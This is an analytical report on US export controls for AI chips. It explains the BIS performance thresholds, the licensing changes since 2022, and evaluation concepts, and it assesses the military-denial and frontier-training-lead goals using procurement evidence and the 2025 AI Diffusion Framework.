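# Measurable objectives for AI chip export controls: what each goal implies and how success could be judged

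## AI chip controls and the basic terms of policy evaluation

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain advanced processors to certain countries or customers. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It first restricted AI chips as a class in October 2022 and has rewritten the rules several times since. Officials have given more than one goal for the controls, and a rule that serves one goal well can serve another badly. Judging the rules therefore requires some knowledge of how they work and a few terms from programme evaluation, the study of whether public policies achieve their intended goals.

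### Which chips, and how BIS rates them

Most of the chips in question are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images. A GPU performs many simple calculations at once. Training or running an AI model consists largely of such calculations, so GPUs now supply most of the world's AI compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. The American company Nvidia leads the market.

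BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step is a multiplication followed by an addition. A chip that performs 500 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000, a little above the rating of Nvidia's H200. If the same chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, the result is again 16,000. Multiplying by b puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, high-precision arithmetic on one scale. When the results differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest.

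The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, close copies of its restricted chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that BIS made the change because buyers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and because some small chips fell under the TPP threshold while matching the best chips for efficiency. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the two tiers as they stood in 2025.

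| Category | A chip falls in it if |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is 4,800 or more; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP is from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density is from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Two chips with the same total processing performance (TPP) can be treated differently because of their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7 and falls in the upper control tier. With the same TPP and a die area of 800 square millimetres, a chip has a density of 2.5 and falls in neither tier. Separate entries cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI processors, and servers that contain listed chips.

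None of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs from before 2019 meets the 2022 or the 2025 criteria, while most of those from 2020 onwards do. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the TPP of the B300, the strongest model on sale in the United States in 2025, at 3.54 times that of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export. TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance. It doesn't include the size and speed of a chip's memory, which matter a lot in AI work, so two chips with the same TPP can perform quite differently in practice.

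### Who needs a licence, and how BIS decides

The law covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so a distributor abroad may need a licence to resell a chip it bought legally.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the licensing rules since 19 November 2026. Sellers need a licence to send advanced computing items to three BIS country groups: D:1 (countries that raise national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS cited the risk of diversion, meaning the smuggling or resale of controlled chips to a prohibited user. Customers in those five countries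 that are headquartered in the US can qualify for an exclusion. A further requirement depends on how the chips are used, and applies to data centres anywhere that supply significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts, with no presumed outcome. Moving from the first policy to the second can turn a near-ban into managed trade without changing which chips or countries are covered.

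The review policy also affects what licensing statistics mean. Firms that expect a refusal may never apply, so a low number of refusals could mean either that the control is strict enough to deter applications or that BIS approves nearly everything.

### The main steps since October 2022

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for exports to China of high-end AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
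- October 2023: BIS replaces the connection test with performance density and extends the controls to 43 more countries.
- December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 companies to the Entity List, its register of firms that suppliers may not freely serve.
- January 2025: BIS issues the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extends chip licensing worldwide.
- May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the framework.
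- December 2025: the US government agrees to sales of the H200 to approved customers abroad, for a 25 percent fee.
- January 2026: BIS moves applications to sell H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS extends licensing to data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

### What Congress wanted export controls to do

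Congress stated the purposes of export controls in the 2018 Act, in a section now codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4811. Security comes first. The United States is to restrict items that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" to the detriment of its own security, but only after fully considering the economic impact. The section's second paragraph adds the aim of preserving American military superiority.

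In the third paragraph, Congress states that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors", and that this leadership requires American companies to be competitive in global markets. Officials must evaluate "on an ongoing basis" how the controls affect leadership and competitiveness, and use what they learn to avoid harming that leadership.

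Congress did not rank these purposes in the section. It allowed officials to use their authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives", which gives them little guidance when a control protects security but reduces sales, or the reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes balancing security and export competitiveness as a hard problem for Congress and the executive over several decades. Slowing another country's progress in AI is not among the purposes, so an official who wants controls for that reason has to argue that it reduces military potential, preserves military superiority, or protects American leadership.

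Section 4811 requires evaluation but contains no measure of leadership, no starting value and no date by which anything should have changed.

### A job-training course as an example

Evaluators have terms for each of these missing parts, and the terms are easier to learn from a smaller policy than a chip control. Carol Weiss's 1995 essay *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* uses the example of a job-training course that teaches disadvantaged young people craft skills and working habits, such as turning up on time. Suppose a town council runs such a course. The town's figures below are invented.

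The goal is the result the council is working toward, which here is to get young people into work. This is close to the definition in OMB (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies on planning and reporting. An output is the amount of products or services that a programme delivers. OMB's examples are the number of inspections an agency completes and the number of people who finish a job-training programme. An outcome is the result those services are meant to achieve, which here is young people in jobs.

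A program can easily meet its output goal without achieving the intended outcome. The council may train 300 people a year, more than it planned, in a trade for which no local employer is hiring. OMB therefore presses agencies to set outcome goals where they can. An agency that uses an output instead should have evidence, or at least a clear argument, that the output and the outcome move together.

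An indicator is a measurable value that shows the state of something. The council might choose the share of the town's 18- to 24-year-olds who have a job, or the share who have kept a job for a year. The choice matters because a course that pushes people into short-lived work does well on the first indicator and badly on the second. The baseline is the indicator's value before the programme, say 50 percent. The target is the value the council wants by a stated date, say 60 percent within two years. An aim such as "help young people into work" becomes what OMB calls a performance goal once it has an indicator, a target and a time period.

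Two years later the figure is 58 percent, two points below the council's target and eight above the baseline. Neither difference measures the course's effect. A neighbouring town without a course also started at 50 percent and has reached 55, because employers across the region have been hiring. Its 55 percent is an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the course. On that estimate, the course accounts for three of the eight points.

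Attribution means showing how much of a change came from the policy. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the Treasury-backed evaluation guide for British officials, lists the usual competing explanations as broader trends, coincidence, other programmes and selection bias. In the town example, selection bias would arise if the keenest young people signed up for the course and would have found work anyway. A simple comparison with the baseline rules out none of these explanations. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates such before-and-after designs as a weak estimate of the counterfactual, especially when there is only one measurement before the policy and one after.

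An indicator can also understate a policy's effect. If the region had gone into recession and the neighbouring town had dropped to 45 percent, a steady 50 percent in the first town would look like failure, even though the course had produced a gain of five points. Likewise, a chip control can be working even while a rival's AI models improve, if they would have improved faster without the control.

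Real effects of job training tend to be modest. Weiss cites a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego that policy circles considered a great success. After two years, about 6 percent more of the participants than of a control group had jobs, and the gap had narrowed by the fifth year.

Agencies do not always use a control group to judge a programme. *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, distinguishes performance measurement, the ongoing tracking of results against goals, from programme evaluation, a separate study of whether a programme is working and why. An outcome evaluation examines whether a programme met its objectives but, by the Office of Management and Budget's definition, cannot show that the programme was the reason. An impact evaluation addresses cause by estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have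 happened without the programme.

### Theory of change

If the course turns out to have had no effect, the council will need a theory of change to work out why. This is a written account of the steps by which the programme should produce its result and the assumption behind each step. GAO calls a diagram of the same thing, running from inputs and activities to outputs and outcomes, a logic model. The *Magenta Book* asks officials to record how strong the evidence is for each assumption, and suggests that they also write down why each step might fail.

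Weiss wrote that "all policy is theory", meaning that whoever makes a policy is predicting that if the government does one thing, another will follow. She broke the prediction behind job training into more than a dozen small steps. Young people have to hear about the course, sign up and attend regularly. The trainers have to teach well, and the trainees have to learn the skills and the habits. They must then look for work, find jobs with adequate pay in the area, be acceptable to employers, perform well and stay in the job.

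An employment figure alone cannot show which of these links broke. If attendance collapsed in the second month, the council might pay a stipend or provide child care. If the trainees finished but no employer had vacancies, money spent on better teaching would be wasted, and the mistake would be the belief that young people lack jobs because they lack skills. Weiss offered rival explanations for youth unemployment, including a shortage of decent entry-level jobs in the wider economy. She also argued that tracking the small steps as they happen makes it more plausible that the programme, not outside events, caused a result, though she added that evaluators had completed only a few large studies of this kind.

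The first draft of the theory will probably be wrong somewhere. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, reviewed six published theory-based evaluations and found none in which the original theory was completely right. Six is a small sample, but the finding fits the *Magenta Book*'s advice to keep revising the theory as evidence comes in.

A chip control has a similar chain. BIS refuses a licence, and the buyer does not get the chip. The buyer fails to find an equivalent through diversion, rented access to a data centre abroad, or domestic substitution, which means replacing imported American chips with chips from the buyer's own country. The buyer therefore has less compute, and a project that needed it is delayed, turns out worse, or never happens. The refused licences are an output, and the effect on the project is the outcome. The chain assumes that the buyer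 cannot find an equivalent, and Congress accepted in section 4811 that controls by one country alone are generally less effective on items that foreign suppliers also offer widely. The evaluator also has no comparison case like the council's neighbour, since there is no second China that went without the controls.

The outcome at the end of the chain depends on the goal, and American officials have pursued three. The military-denial goal is to keep advanced chips out of a rival's armed forces and weapons programmes. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) gives this as the purpose of the 2022 and 2023 rules. The slowdown goal is to slow a rival's training of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, or to keep a lead over that rival. CSIS traces this goal to September 2022, when the national security adviser Jake Sullivan called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies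 such as AI. The market-share goal is to keep foreign customers, including Chinese ones, buying American chips and software. BIS (2026) endorsed the global adoption of American technology in the same November announcement that closed off remote access.

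## The October 2022 rule: denying China's military advanced chips

BIS explained the military-denial goal most fully in the October 2022 rule that began the chip controls and in its October 2023 revision. Officials named the Chinese military activities they wanted to hinder but gave no baseline, target, or timeline for results.

### The purposes BIS stated

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) opens with the agency's reasons for acting. BIS wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", and also for intelligence work and surveillance. According to the agency, China was already using advanced chips and supercomputers to:

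- make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate;
- run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming;
- do the calculations for designing and testing weapons, among them nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles;
- analyse battlefield effects;
- monitor and track its own citizens, which BIS treated as a human rights concern.

BIS required a licence for every shipment of a listed chip to China, whether or not the buyer was military, and officials reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. The same rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed China was using for nuclear explosive work.

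A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the same purpose and explained more fully how AI related to it. Developers train AI models on advanced chips, and a military can use those models to improve the design and use of its weapons. BIS also wrote that it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership or interfere unduly with commercial trade. One member of the public doubted that the United States, acting alone, could keep the lead Jake Sullivan wanted. Officials replied that the controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy, and justified them by the threat to national security and human rights. The slowdown goal was therefore present from the start, but BIS defended the rule on military grounds.

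Officials promised in 2023 to review the controls regularly and change them where that would make them more effective, but they did not say what they would count as effective.

### From a refused licence to a weaker weapon

For military users, the chain from a refused licence to a delayed project has five links, and each depends on an assumption.

| Link | Assumption |
|---|---|
| BIS refuses licences, and sellers do not ship | The thresholds cover the chips that matter, and sellers comply |
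| Military users cannot buy the chips another way | Resellers, smugglers and existing stocks cannot fill even a small order |
| Military users cannot rent the same compute, or use AI models that others trained on it | Chinese data centres and AI companies cannot or will not serve them |
| Military users end up with less compute | Chinese-made chips are not a good enough replacement |
| Military systems arrive later, work less well or never arrive | Those systems need advanced chips, and compute is harder to get than data, engineers or trained officers |

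Nvidia soon weakened the first link by designing the A800 and H800 to fit under the 2022 thresholds. BIS said in 2023 that it had chosen to control "key gateway items" that Chinese organisations needed and China did not make. It acknowledged that the controls might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers to replace foreign ones, and asked the public for evidence about what those suppliers could do.

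A commenter challenged the last link, arguing that China's military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which American controls hardly affect. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but called such chips critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers used in weapons design. That answer narrows the goal considerably. A delay in ordinary missiles, vehicles or radios would not be evidence that the rule worked, because the rule was never likely to delay them. BIS also did not estimate how many advanced chips a hypersonic missile programme uses, and the second link depends heavily on that number.

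### What Chinese military buyers have asked for

Much of the public evidence on the second and third links comes from procurement notices. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its smaller purchase requests so that companies can bid, and public universities do the same.

The closest thing to a baseline comes from *Silicon Twist*, a report that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) released before the rule. It examined 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design.

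The Chinese military kept requesting Nvidia chips after October 2022. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. He concluded that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not end the military's access. Sellers often hid American processors inside servers they described as domestic. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports, from the same research, that military units and academies asked for specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of those requests were for the A100, which BIS restricted in 2022, or the A800. The count starts three years before the first rule, and the A800 was legal until late 2023, so an unknown share of the 540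 requests broke no American control.

The individual orders are mostly small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, a more powerful successor to the A100, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites this as one of hundreds of military requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Another unit wanted ten million core-hours on a rented supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide A100s or an older Nvidia chip.

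Universities are a second channel. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research non-profit C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million under contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, often as single lines within large mixed orders. Some of these purchases have only a loose connection to the armed forces. For example, a medical centre at Peking University, which has indirect ties to the defence industry, was buying for a hospital's AI platform.

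Northwestern Polytechnical University is a much clearer case. It works on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records for Reuters and found that the university bought two H200s for its management school in October 2026, through a Chinese supplier, for about $123,000. Earlier in the year, its cybersecurity school had rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months to train AI models. Another of its institutes had bought time on at least 24 A100s for simulations of structures and fluid flow, of the kind aircraft and missile designers run. The records contained little about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were.

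The CSET and C4ADS counts can't be compared, because CSET counted purchases by military units and defence companies while C4ADS counted purchases by universities. Their annual rates are similar, since CSET found 97 chips in 2020 and the C4ADS figure of 56 in six and a half months works out at about 103 a year. But even two counts of the same buyers would not show what the military would have bought without the controls. Demand for AI chips has grown enormously everywhere since 2020, so a military that still bought about 100 a year might otherwise have bought thousands.

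The notices also leave out classified purchases, and many are requests, which do not prove that anyone delivered the chips. Award notices are better evidence, because Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fill the order before they announce the winner. The PLA can also stop publishing notices, and the requests behind one large CSET study are no longer online. A fall in the number of notices could therefore mean that buyers had stopped seeking the chips or that they had become more careful about publishing. McFaul and Bresnick wrote that their documents do not let them assess the scale of the military's use of American chips.

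### Is a nationwide ban needed to stop a small buyer?

The hardest assumption to defend is that BIS must deny chips to all of China to deny them to its military. If the military wants only a few hundred chips a year, banning sales to a country of 1.4 billion people is an expensive and perhaps ineffective way to prevent it from getting them.

The first argument for a broad ban is that military and civilian customers are hard to tell apart. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, Beijing has worked to remove the barriers between civilian research, private business and the defence industry. BIS argued in both rules that this makes it hard for exporters and officials to know which sales will have only civilian uses. Before the first rule, CSET had judged that controls on named military users would probably not be enough, because the military often buys finished AI systems from universities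 and private companies, which buy American chips themselves.

Later evidence supports this. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The great majority of these companies, and of the research institutions among the 338, were under no American sanctions. An official who tried to list every military supplier would face a long and changing list of small firms, two-thirds of them founded after 2010. The dataset covers only public notices and the researchers do not regard it as representative, but adding classified contracts could only lengthen the list.

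A second argument is that slowing China's commercial AI developers will also hold back its armed forces. McFaul and Bresnick infer this from PLA requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In one request from August 2025, a unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing and the analysis of flight paths and images. Another document described a DeepSeek-based system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. Companies trained many of these models on American-designed chips. Controls aimed at military buyers could not hold back the armed forces in this way, because the buyer of the chips is a civilian company with ordinary customers.

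The first argument against this goal is that controls could stop most chips without leaving the military short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese buyers want a million advanced chips a year and the controls stop 95 percent of them. The other 50,000 still arrive through smuggling or resale. If the military wants 1,000 and the state can give it priority, the military gets all of them, and only hospitals, internet companies and civilian researchers go short. The controls would have to stop more than 99.9 percent of the chips before the military went short. A large army with government backing is also better placed than almost any other buyer to get a small supply by other means.

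The known orders are about as small as this argument requires. In the 2023 and 2024 notices that include a price, the average AI-related contract was worth about $256,000, enough to buy four H200s at the price Northwestern Polytechnical paid if the whole sum went on chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports that an Nvidia spokesman defended the company against the WireScreen findings by saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips. That is true of training a frontier model, but it is irrelevant to a laboratory that wants sixteen chips to model infrared signatures, the kind of work BIS said it wanted to stop.

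Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has raised a different objection, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. The procurement notices are evidence against the first claim, since PLA units keep requesting Nvidia products by name. The notices also include many requirements for domestic technology, so this preference may be changing.

For weapons simulation and other work that needs tens of chips, the arithmetic is the stronger argument on present evidence. Costello's finding of shortages supports the controls by showing that military buyers do not always get what they want, but a shortage does not by itself show that a missile was delayed. A broad ban could matter much more for systems that would need very large amounts of compute, such as big models running across a whole force. The argument from commercial models also has force, but it changes what BIS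 would have to measure. If the military gains from DeepSeek's progress, then denying the military means slowing DeepSeek, and the military-denial goal depends on the slowdown goal. Slowing DeepSeek would still leave a gap, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the PLA can adopt any openly released model.

### Chips in weapons and the time to field AI systems

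Two other indicators follow from the goal, and both concern what happens after a purchase. The first is whether Chinese weapons contain American chips. Investigators can take apart a recovered missile or drone and trace its components, which gives firm evidence of what reached the factory. However, few modern Chinese weapons reach foreign laboratories outside wartime. The bigger difficulty is that much of what BIS wanted to prevent leaves no trace in the weapon. Engineers could design a missile on a hundred H100s without putting any in the missile itself, so for weapons design this indicator would be zero whether the rule succeeded or failed.

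The other indicator is the time the PLA takes to put an AI system into service. It is the closest of the three to the outcome, but no study here measures it. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Buyers often wanted delivery within three to six months, but most requests were for small sums, probably for trials and prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers could not tell whether the armed forces adopted anything the projects produced. The deadlines show only when buyers wanted delivery, so time to field would have to be measured from the request to regular use by a unit.

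McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 public award notices for AI contracts from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, while the controls were in force. The increase shows that the PLA kept buying AI, but it is weak evidence about the rule's effect, because most of the contracts were for software, drones, sensors and services that may need no restricted chips. An evaluator would learn more by comparing projects that depend on advanced chips with projects that do not. A slowdown after 2022 in only the first group would be some evidence that the rule had an effect.

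### An audit of licences

The US government has audited one part of the chain, BIS's approval of export licences. *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), by the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, covers how BIS handles the danger from military-civil fusion. The auditors sampled 76 of the 17,801 licences for China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022. They found none approved contrary to BIS regulations and concluded that the approval process was adequate in reducing the risk of controlled goods helping China's military.

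For each licence, the auditors checked whether the officer had followed the procedure. They asked whether the application was complete, the classification number matched the item, the stated use was normal in the industry, and no listing of the customer barred the sale. They also confirmed that the officer had consulted other departments and that a senior colleague had signed.

All of these checks concern the file, and they end before the goods leave the United States. Nobody visited a customer to see where an item had gone or how it was being used. A trading company that was on no list, gave an ordinary industrial purpose and then sold the item to a missile laboratory would have passed every check, and most of the PLA's smaller AI suppliers are on no list. In programme evaluation terms, the audit measured the quality of an output, like an inspector confirming that the town's training course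 had enrolled only eligible people. The audit's title, however, refers to reduced threats, which are an outcome.

Finding no errors in 76 files does not rule out errors among all 17,801. Even if the sample had been a simple random one, the result would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 4 percent, or almost 700 licences. The period under review also ended on 30 September 2022, three weeks before the new chip controls took effect on 21 October, so none of the 76 approvals fell under those controls. A similar audit of later years would have few approvals to examine because of the presumption of denial, and it would miss chips smuggled into China, which never produce an application.

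Outsiders cannot easily do the work themselves. When a commenter asked BIS to publish fuller statistics on pending, refused and returned applications, the agency answered that the law requires it to withhold much licensing information unless releasing it is in the national interest.

The auditors did criticise BIS over technology released to foreign nationals inside the United States. American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. BIS had exempted such releases from the new chip licensing requirements, partly because it feared that companies would lose skilled staff. It relied on the companies to guard their own technology, and senior officials told the auditors that they had no programme for checking whether those safeguards worked. In August 2024 BIS agreed to the recommendation that it act to reduce the risk.

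## The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025: keeping a lead in frontier training

The slowdown goal is to hold back the training of the most capable models, so a chip in an internet company's data centre matters as much as one in a missile laboratory. Officials therefore do not need to tell military buyers from civilian ones. BIS pursued this goal most broadly in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a January 2025 rule that extended chip licensing to the whole world. BIS never enforced the framework, so there are no results to measure, but its limits show how officials tried to quantify a lead in AI.

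### From a couple of generations to the largest possible lead

*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) describes the earlier American policy as a "sliding scale", which required staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

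The older standard was modest, and an official could have checked it by counting the generations between the best American chip and the best foreign one. Checking whether a lead is as large as possible requires knowing what other policies would have achieved. Sullivan was also speaking mainly about chips. He listed AI among several computing technologies, including microelectronics and quantum information systems, and did not mention frontier models.

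Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw BIS, described the aim of chip export controls differently over time. In December 2023 she told the Reagan National Defense Forum that the United States could not let China have its most advanced chips, and that she would restrict any chip redesigned to fall below a threshold the next day. A year later she told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was a fool's errand and that American investment at home mattered more than export controls. Her department issued the framework the following month.

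By January 2025 the aim had moved from chips to model training. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the framework, lists "keeping frontier training at home" among the benefits. According to the same fact sheet, officials also wanted to deny countries of concern advanced AI systems and the compute to train them, and wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". The last of these aims belongs to the market-share goal.

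### Country groups and chip caps

BIS sorted countries into three groups. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and rules, preserves the regulatory text as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

- Eighteen allies and partners, among them Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, faced a presumption of approval, and most buyers there could use an exception that removed the need for a licence.
- China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau faced a presumption of denial.
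- Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil, faced a presumption of approval until its licensed chips reached a cap. After that BIS would refuse.

BIS wrote the caps in TPP, and the White House translated them into numbers of advanced GPUs.

| Who the limit applied to | Limit in the rule | White House equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP | about 1,700 GPUs |
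| A country in the middle group, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 GPUs |
| The same country after a security agreement with Washington | up to 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 GPUs |
| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5.064 billion TPP | 320,000 GPUs |

The cap of 790 million TPP equaled about 50,000 Nvidia H200s, at roughly 15,800 TPP each. Because the cap was in TPP, it would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. A country buying only B300s, which have 3.54 times the TPP of an H200, would have reached it at about 14,000 chips.

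Small orders did not count towards the country cap. Neither did the separate allowance for approved companies, so two such companies in one country could have held 640,000 GPUs between them. To be approved, a company had to meet security standards, show that it had no ties to the militaries of embargoed countries, and report its chip inventory to BIS twice a year.

Different limits applied to large cloud companies from the United States and the 18 partners that received global approval. Each could place no more than 25 percent of its AI compute outside these 19 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. These percentages come closest to describing a lead, since they would have stayed the same as the industry grew. But they limited only where American and allied companies put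 their chips, and did not take Chinese compute into account.

### Model weights

BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, puts the starting threshold at 10^26 computational operations. The rule required a licence to send the weights of closed models above that level abroad, with a presumption of denial for organisations from outside the partner group. It did not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

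The threshold was to rise as open models improved. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If a Chinese company had released an open model equal to a closed American one, the American weights could have fallen outside the control. This was the only restriction in the framework that depended on measured AI ability, and it compared closed models with open ones, regardless of country.

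A developer with a country's whole chip allocation could have trained a model large enough for BIS to control. The country cap, a TPP of 790 million, corresponds to about 5 × 10^19 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, reaching the control threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 23 days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, but even at 40 percent of peak the run takes about 59 days. To prevent such training, the framework relied on conditions other than the cap, chiefly a ban on training models above the threshold in approved companies' data centres outside the partner group.

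### Withdrawal before enforcement

Companies did not have to comply with most of the framework until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) records that the framework was still legally in effect in May 2026. GAO also ruled that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the framework on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that it had "never been enforced". According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts, an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

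The Commerce Department said it withdrew the framework to "maintain global AI dominance". The Biden White House had said the framework was needed to strengthen American leadership in AI. Both administrations claimed the same goal for opposite policies, and neither had named a quantity that could show which was right.

### How a refused licence becomes a lead

The slowdown goal is based on the expectation that refusing licences leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips, but substitutes weaken that effect. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that in 2024 China legally imported about a million chips that Nvidia had downgraded for the Chinese market. Until 2024, a shell company also illegally obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

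Fewer chips should mean less compute for the companies that train frontier models, but a government can reduce this effect by directing the country's chips to a few of those companies. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the trade researcher Barath Harithas, argues that China will probably concentrate its chips in very large clusters so that at least one laboratory can nearly match American ones. On this view, a country with a third of its rival's compute can still train a model of the same size.

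Less compute should in turn mean later or weaker models. The evidence is the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as their training runs grow. Miller reports that US officials were following the scaling laws closely before the October 2022 rule. By mid-2025 developers were putting more of their effort into models that do extra computing while answering a question, which would make chips relatively less important for training and more important for serving users.

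Whether a lead in models improves security depends on what officials fear. Harithas describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would dominate for a century. If so, getting there first matters most, and a lead of one month might be enough. The White House fact sheet, however, lists the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyber attacks and run mass surveillance. A rival can do these things once its models are good enough, even if American models are much better by then. For these threats, an evaluator would need to track when Chinese models reach a given ability. If American developers speed up while Chinese developers continue at the same pace, the gap widens but that date does not move.

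### Why a lead is not yet an objective

A performance goal needs an indicator, a baseline, a target and a date, and the aim of keeping a lead lacks all four. The aim also needs a stated rival. China is the obvious one, but the framework capped chips for more than a hundred other countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted to keep cap-like restrictions on countries able to "leapfrog the U.S. lead" and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia (CNAS, 2025). A policy that held both of them back while China caught up would succeed or fail depending on which rival the goal named.

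A country could aim to lead in chip technology, total compute, the quality of its best model, or the number of people and businesses that use its AI. Supporters of the framework often chose compute. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, told the government that American dominance in AI was "contingent on America's continued compute advantage". This treats compute as a means to dominance, so an evaluator who measured only compute would be assuming that a compute lead produces dominance, which is the claim that most needs testing.

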